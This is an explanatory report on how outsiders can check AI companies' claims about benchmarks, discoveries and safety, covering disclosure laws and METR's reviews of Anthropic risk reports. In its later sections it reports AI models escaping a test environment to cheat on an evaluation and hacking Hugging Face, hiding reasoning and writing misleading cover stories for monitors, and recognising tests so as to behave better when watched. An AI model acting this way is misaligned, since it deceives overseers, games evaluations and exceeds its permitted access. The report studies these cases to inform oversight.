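OpenAI also had access to some of the problems that other companies lacked, according to Our World in Data's description of the dataset. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but a benchmark of this kind measures a model's problem-solving only if the answers weren't in its training data, which outsiders could not inspect. They could have learned something by comparing o3's scores on the problems OpenAI had access to with its scores on the rest.

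AI has since become very good at this kind of mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, which Epoch then declared saturated. Anyone who took the gap in o3's scores as a sign that AI was bad at mathematics was wrong. But GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't show how o3 performed in December 2024.

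### DeepSeek-R1 under peer review

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power could test how well it reasoned. In September, the company published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called this rare for an AI company.

Outsiders could already test the model, so the review was most useful for what couldn't be learned from the weights. The referees asked DeepSeek to describe R1 in less human terms and to give more technical detail, especially about safety and the kinds of data it had used. The company did both, Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also disclosed that training R1 had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from.

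One of the referees, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand," which let others verify and improve its methods. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

The hardest question in the review was where R1's reasoning ability had come from. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 largely by trial and error, rewarding correct answers instead of showing it worked examples. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had taken a shortcut by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its starting model had been exposed to AI-written text on the web.

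Lewis Tunstall, another referee, told Gibney that he couldn't be completely sure of this. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without any copying. Those results are strong evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek itself didn't copy, because a company may copy even when it doesn't need to.

Peer review also left some of the evidence hidden. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a critic of the *Nature* paper, suggests that test questions may have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination, and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits. A referee can ask a company what was in its training data but usually can't verify the answer.

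### Proofs from models that outsiders couldn't use

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. They didn't need access to the model, because a proof contains everything needed to check it.

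OpenAI followed this in October by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had built many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of simple conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, so that for some fixed $\delta > 0$ every algorithm would need at least

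$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps in the worst case. OpenAI's proof shows that there is no such $\delta$.

Lance Fortnow (2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof came in a form that the program Lean could check. Lean tests each logical step mechanically, regardless of who wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the statement being proved is the negation of the hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof. Within days, other researchers had posted simpler proofs, so people were already using the result, which is how remaining errors are ordinarily caught.

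Anthropic then posted its own refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the company, an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its proof. Any competent specialist can check the algorithm, but she can't tell from it when it was found or whether a person helped, because the proof would be the same if a person had suggested the key idea.

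A correct proof can also leave a dispute about credit. In September, OpenAI said that its agents had solved a million-dollar mathematics problem, and a mathematician accused the models of using some of his work without acknowledgement. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that mentions the dispute. Whether he was right depends on what the models had read and how they used it, and readers may not be able to tell that from the proof alone.

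### The disputed discovery in viral DNA

Biologists had a similar argument that month, with much less to check. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. It stores short sequences between regularly spaced DNA repeats and uses them to find its targets.

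Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on 20 of these for human readers. One of the 20 systems was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART.

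Other biologists can check much of this. They can look for the repeats in the viral DNA, and they can infect bacteria with the virus to see whether the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA, as Anthropic's laboratory found. Nobody has shown what ART does, or that it can edit genes. Lucas Harrington, a biologist, argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

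Most of the argument, though, was about how Claude had found the system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this but had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts that Mestre told *The New York Times* he was worried Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he wanted to know whether Claude had reasoned its way to the discovery or had drawn partly on his team's work.

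Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that he wasn't alleging deliberate copying and couldn't demonstrate it. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ somewhat. According to the announcement, people contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely." The more precise technical report describes a search that ran without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." These accounts are compatible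 if "discovery" refers only to the first phase. Even then, people chose the enzyme family and wrote the prompt, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues do offer evidence about how Claude found the repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, they cite transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised that the repeats were unusual, and they trace this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, that counts somewhat against the idea that Claude was recalling Mestre's enzymes. But something in its training could still have made this particular family look interesting, and an outsider can't examine the training data to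 find out.

Rerunning the search wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model would have the same training. A better experiment would use a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model also picked out ART, the team's conversations could not have been necessary. Only Anthropic is in a good position to run this experiment, and outsiders would again have to trust its account of what the older model had learned.

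Mestre's account is just as hard to check, because his findings are also unpublished. If he showed dated drafts to a neutral biologist, she could judge whether he had described the same system, but not whether Anthropic had used his work. The resemblance by itself is weak evidence of a leak. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems," and a capable AI might well find a pattern that several groups have already noticed.

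### Why a claim of safety has no such proof

Researchers can study ART without resolving the argument about Claude and Mestre, and they can use the new algorithm for 3-SAT without knowing who had the key idea. Doubts about the origin of either result need not undermine it. A claim that a model is *not* dangerous is different, because the only evidence for it is an account of how someone looked for danger and failed to find it.

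Suppose a company reports that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. To check this, an outsider would need to know which questions the testers asked, how hard they tried to get dangerous answers, what tools they gave the model and how they judged its answers, because she has no object to inspect, such as a proof or a DNA sequence. If the testers chose any of these badly, the company could report the test result accurately and still be wrong about the model.

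It takes only one convincing demonstration to show that a model can do something dangerous. To show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every question that anyone might ask, in every setting. Testing can only make such a failure less likely. If a model would fail on a random request with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

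$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that passes 1,000 tests could still plausibly fail on 0.3% of requests. At a million similar requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble the requests, whereas someone who wants a weapon will keep rewording the question until something works.

The o3 dispute adds another reason for caution. OpenAI's o3 model solved about 10% or about 25% of the problems, depending on the version and the setup. OpenAI wanted a high score in mathematics, so it had good reason to look for the best setup. But a company testing for dangerous abilities hopes for a low score, and it may get one, without anyone being dishonest, by giving the model too little computing time or stopping too soon.

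Lean can't help much here either, since someone would first have to write the claim as an exact mathematical statement. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing why, have the same requirement. Computer scientists can write such a statement for 3-SAT, but nobody knows how to write one for "this model won't help a novice make a weapon."

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can at least run their own tests, as Epoch did with o3. Before that, they have to judge how dangerous the model is largely from the company's description of its internal work.

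## What AI companies claim about their internal safety work

AI companies describe their safety work mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a standing document that lists the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic also writes longer risk reports. Most claims in these documents are of four kinds, and a reader would need different evidence for each: what a model can't do, how well a safeguard works, whether a model behaves better than the last one, and whether the company's own use of its models is under control.

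### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A reader needs to know the details of the tests and what score would have made the company call the model dangerous. In 2025, companies usually published little besides the scores.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, reviewed that year's reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman found that the companies seldom explained why their results indicated safety. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation," and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell short of the company's threshold for dangerous biological ability, without saying what result would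 have crossed it. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

Anthropic said of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one of its biology tests was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it said only that the models were below the threshold on that test, and didn't repeat the warning.

One commenter replied that very high thresholds were defensible because these tests don't require the long memory or learning on the job that a real weapons project would. That may well have been right, but a company that believed it could have said so in a sentence or two and let readers argue about it.

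Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so weaker elicitation may not explain the whole gap, but the company didn't explain what else was different.

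A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent tries has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Someone who can easily recognise a good answer will care about the 65%. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The largest gap was at Meta. Other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests couldn't support it.

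Much of this is now out of date. Later in 2025, the three companies and xAI said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities after all, and began to rely on safeguards instead. The same has happened with hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The leading companies have also improved their elicitation by testing versions of their models that don't refuse dangerous requests and giving them better software tools.

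But the index's reviewers found that no company had run an *uplift trial* on the flagship models they graded. In such a trial, one group of novices attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its tests either. Stein-Perlman's site on companies' safety claims was last updated in September 2025, so one of the few people who checked these reports line by line seems to have stopped.

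A company's safety tests can also cover a different model from the one it releases. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog, Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 release of an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the watchdog that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old safety tests applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used that model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

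### Claims that a safeguard works

A company that says its filters stop people from getting help with weapons should be able to say how many people attacked the filters, how skilled they were, how long they had and how often they got through. Readers also need to know whether the filters are switched on for every user. Companies have good reason to leave out the details of attacks that worked, at least until they fix the weaknesses.

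*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks," which are single methods that work on almost any forbidden question. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

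Publishing such failures makes a company's claims about a safeguard more believable, because a report that testers found nothing could just mean they were bad at finding flaws. But the published failures are evidence about the filters before they were repaired. Readers have to take the company's word that the repairs held and that nobody has since found another way through.

### Claims that a model behaves better

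When a company says its new model lies or sabotages work less than the old one, the reader needs results for both models on the same tests and some reason to think the models behaved as they would in ordinary use. The second requirement has become hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

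The same problem can make a new model seem better behaved than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 50% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%. The company could then truthfully announce that measured misbehaviour had fallen by 80%. To rule this out, a company would have to publish how often each model seemed to know it was being tested, and ideally some results from real use.

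Companies also decide which models a test applies to. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time. Because xAI published the scores, outsiders could at least see how it applied its own rule.

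In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated serious mental-health problems among ChatGPT's users and would relax some restrictions. Steven Adler, who used to lead product-safety work at OpenAI, soon responded in *The New York Times* that the company should prove it. OpenAI had published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in a given week, but no earlier figures to compare them with, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem had shrunk.

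### Claims about models at work inside the company

AI companies use their best models for their own research, often before anyone outside has seen them. The models write training code, generate training data and test other models, so a flawed or hostile one could do a lot of damage. Charnock and his co-authors list what companies should disclose about this work, and pick out four questions as the most useful and least burdensome: what misbehaviour the company watches for and how it will respond, how much more capable its internal models are than its public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

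AI companies have published some details of how they use their own models internally. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, after 24 hours of testing for misaligned behaviour. Readers can't tell from these statements how much the models did unsupervised.

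The timing of tests is also a problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is the only company to have disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use." OpenAI therefore received more specific criticism than the companies that had not disclosed this.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, recounts that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies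 during tests run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

Companies can have good reasons to switch safeguards off in a test, since a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well the model can hack. But the companies' claims about their safeguards covered only the public models. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing, and that published tests may not have matched how the companies used those models. He said the missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but didn't point to a particular one. Chan is an outsider, though he had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The companies' own statements support him on the missing safeguards.

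### Why companies hold back

Charnock and his co-authors list the companies' likely objections to disclosure. A company that reports how it divides its computing power may reveal its research plans or alert rivals to a new model months early. If it reports a sudden shift of computing power towards AI research, competitors may speed up their own. Details of internal monitoring could help thieves, and could help a misaligned model that reads them evade the monitoring. Regular testing takes staff and computing power. Some facts would also make the company look bad.

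The paper proposes addressing most of these concerns by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This works fairly well for trade secrets and security, but less well for embarrassment, because a regulator may be the reader a company most fears embarrassing itself in front of.

Disclosure rules may also discourage a company from looking for problems, since it can't be made to disclose problems it never found. Something similar has happened with safety frameworks. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, on why the company dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. He said the promise created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He is hardly a neutral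 judge of that, but he had little reason to invent the pressure, which is a reason for caution whenever a company reports that its model is just below a threshold.

Charnock and his co-authors still think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim can harm a company if someone later shows it to be false. The strength of that deterrent depends on how likely a false claim is to be exposed.

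### What the law requires companies to show

Three sets of rules now cover much of this. California's came first among the American states, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Its fullest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, now copies most of California's rules, and New York will start to enforce them in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. (Illinois has also passed a law of this sort, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.)

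| | What the public gets | What the government gets | What a company may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new model | A confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | From public documents: whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
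| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same summary every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Reports on each model, including how the company uses it internally; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | From public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

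None of these rules requires companies to publish the tests themselves. In California, a company must summarise its assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any. If it redacts a public document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It doesn't have to send that version to anyone, so nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary, although the state could ask for the original in an investigation.

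SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This part of the law is the most relevant to claims nobody can check, since it gives companies a reason to be careful when making them. But the incentive is small, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face all the rules. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

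SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company writes that framework. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. Anthropic's more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy that California can't enforce in the same way.

The law's definitions also leave gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of such a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it.

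Some AI companies sell nothing. One is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024 to build a safe superhuman AI as its first product. It has published almost nothing about how it plans to do this. Under SB 53, a company with little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or report on its internal use, however powerful its model. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, but nothing if it never does. It must still report critical incidents to the state. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Safe Superintelligence because its index mainly covers companies that have released leading models.

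The index shows how little even a determined outsider can establish from public documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with bad practices from one that merely discloses little about its practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent for their worries about advanced AI, which may have lowered the grades but probably matters less for the comparison between companies.

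California's approach is supposed to go further than this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify it. The report says California still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification also needs people who understand the technology and don't work for the companies, and there aren't many. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the companies' confidential summaries.

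### Employees, leaks and lawsuits

A company's employees are the people best placed to correct its claims. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

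Readers can't judge each anonymous source, and people who are alarmed are more likely to call a journalist. But two dozen sources is a lot, and the companies didn't deny the main points. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it had delayed training a new model. Leaders at both companies had already said in public that development was moving too fast or needed limits. So the leak mostly added details the companies had left out, such as what the models did in internal tests and how many staff were worried, rather than contradicting what they had said.

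Under SB 53, AI companies may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to journalists. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports without names or other identifying details, so the public may learn that someone at an AI company reported a danger but not which company it was. New York's law has no such protections for employees.

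How safe people feel speaking up also depends on the company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the index, published their whistleblowing policies, and the reviewers credited them for it. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it, whatever its policy said.

A state can also demand the documents. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that California had subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. California sued the company in November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public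 nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes this as an accusation of "deceptive safety claims."

These are allegations, though OpenAI had itself admitted that the safeguards were off. It is harder for the court to decide whether OpenAI's earlier public statements were misleading. To show that they were, the state would want to know what people at OpenAI knew when they made them. Internal messages and test records could show this, and the state can subpoena them. Some of that evidence may become public if the case goes to trial, but most of it could stay private if the two sides settle.

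## Anthropic's risk reports and the outsiders who read the full versions

Since 2025, Anthropic has agreed to let outsiders see some of what it leaves out of its public safety claims, without the delay and hostility of a lawsuit. It publishes risk reports and gives METR a fuller private version, so METR's staff can compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote for itself. METR then publishes an *external review*, its own assessment of Anthropic's argument.

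Anthropic planned to publish these reports every three to six months to supplement the system cards it issues with each model. METR has reviewed four of them, at least in part.

### The pilot report on sabotage

The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful acts a model might take on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide a back door in its developer's code, poison the training data of its successors or deliberately do poor safety research. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

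According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the full report alongside the redacted version, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to make, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

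Anthropic removed fairly little from the public version, mostly details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. Anthropic said the missing text would either aid misuse or reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." METR agreed, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal where it occurred. The marks matter because readers, like the buyer in Milgrom's model, can allow for missing data only if they know it is missing.

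One of the removed figures that mattered to METR's verdict was an estimate of how much more *effective compute* Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute counts both training computation and improvements in method. A modest increase would make a sudden leap in ability unlikely. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this estimate with METR, but it didn't publish the figure. METR couldn't verify the estimate.

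METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that a model might pursue bad goals without writing them in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before it answers. This would be more likely if training had penalised the model for reasoning that looked bad, because it might then learn to hide such reasoning.

METR's checklist had asked about training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company, so it doesn't seem that anyone was hiding anything. The staff who wrote the report were wrong about how their own colleagues had trained the model, and they found out because an outsider asked a follow-up question.

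The reviewers had much less success in checking whether Anthropic's answers were honest. They planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist and look for contradictions, but they had interviewed only one by the time they published. They noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview wouldn't reveal much. When METR announced the review, it admitted that it had taken many answers on good faith and that its methods would not hold up against a company that tried to game them.

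### Opus 4.6 and the benefit of hindsight

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. This time METR wrote two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revision dated 3 March. It told readers to prefer the review of the February version because that was what Anthropic had originally written. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have seen a better argument without knowing how much of the improvement was due to the reviewers.

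METR (2026) had a copy that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR again agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It suspected that Opus 4.6 had recognised some of Anthropic's behaviour tests and acted accordingly. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there was more.

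METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, and anyone can check it. But it is available only after the company has decided to release the model, and the risk report might have informed that decision.

### Sixteen colleagues and a survey

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February. In one section, it argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that an AI able to do research by itself could produce dangerous technology, including stronger AI, faster than people could prepare. Anthropic used AI research as its early indicator for other fields because its staff understood that field best.

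Anthropic could no longer rely on its own tests, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

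METR saw the questionnaire, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this sentence is weaker than it sounds. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported the result in the same words even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which few people would find reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write down a percentage.

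Five of the 16 had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and counted the missing answer as a no. METR described the result differently: one person hadn't answered, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. This is a weaker result than "none of the participants," and readers of the public report could not have worked it out.

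Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied danger. Some people who ticked "unlikely" may have misread the question too, but the follow-up could not correct their mistakes. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to think that anyone had put heavy pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may well have led employees to give lower estimates than they would have given to a neutral question. According to the title and opening line, Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached "ASL-4," a level in its safety policy. The table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see."

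METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In an earlier trial, it had randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been about 20% slower. A similar bias at Anthropic would strengthen its conclusion, because employees who overrate Claude and still think it can't replace a junior researcher are probably right. But the programmers were describing work they had just done, while Anthropic's employees had to guess what a new model might do in three months with better software. Nobody knows whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate this.

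Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model can greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose what to study. Anthropic could then truthfully answer that Claude was not a substitute for a researcher, even as progress became dangerously fast.

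METR concluded in May that the evidence was "inadequate to establish" the rating. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the rating anyway, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 had shown the model's limits and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field.

This report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But it left out the questionnaire, the private test suites and the internal monitoring for faster progress, and METR did not assess whether they should have been included. A report without redactions can therefore still omit most of what a critic would need.

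The review also came late. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its objections on 25 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had in mid-July. One was "Model 2," an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low." It left automated research at "low," but a security blogger who read all 186 pages thought it did so with noticeably less conviction. The blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the best task-based tests were no longer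 informative.

By this time, Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for *AI R&D acceleration*, the speed-up of AI research and development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models' overall abilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI doing the research, not to extra computing power or other resources.

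Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

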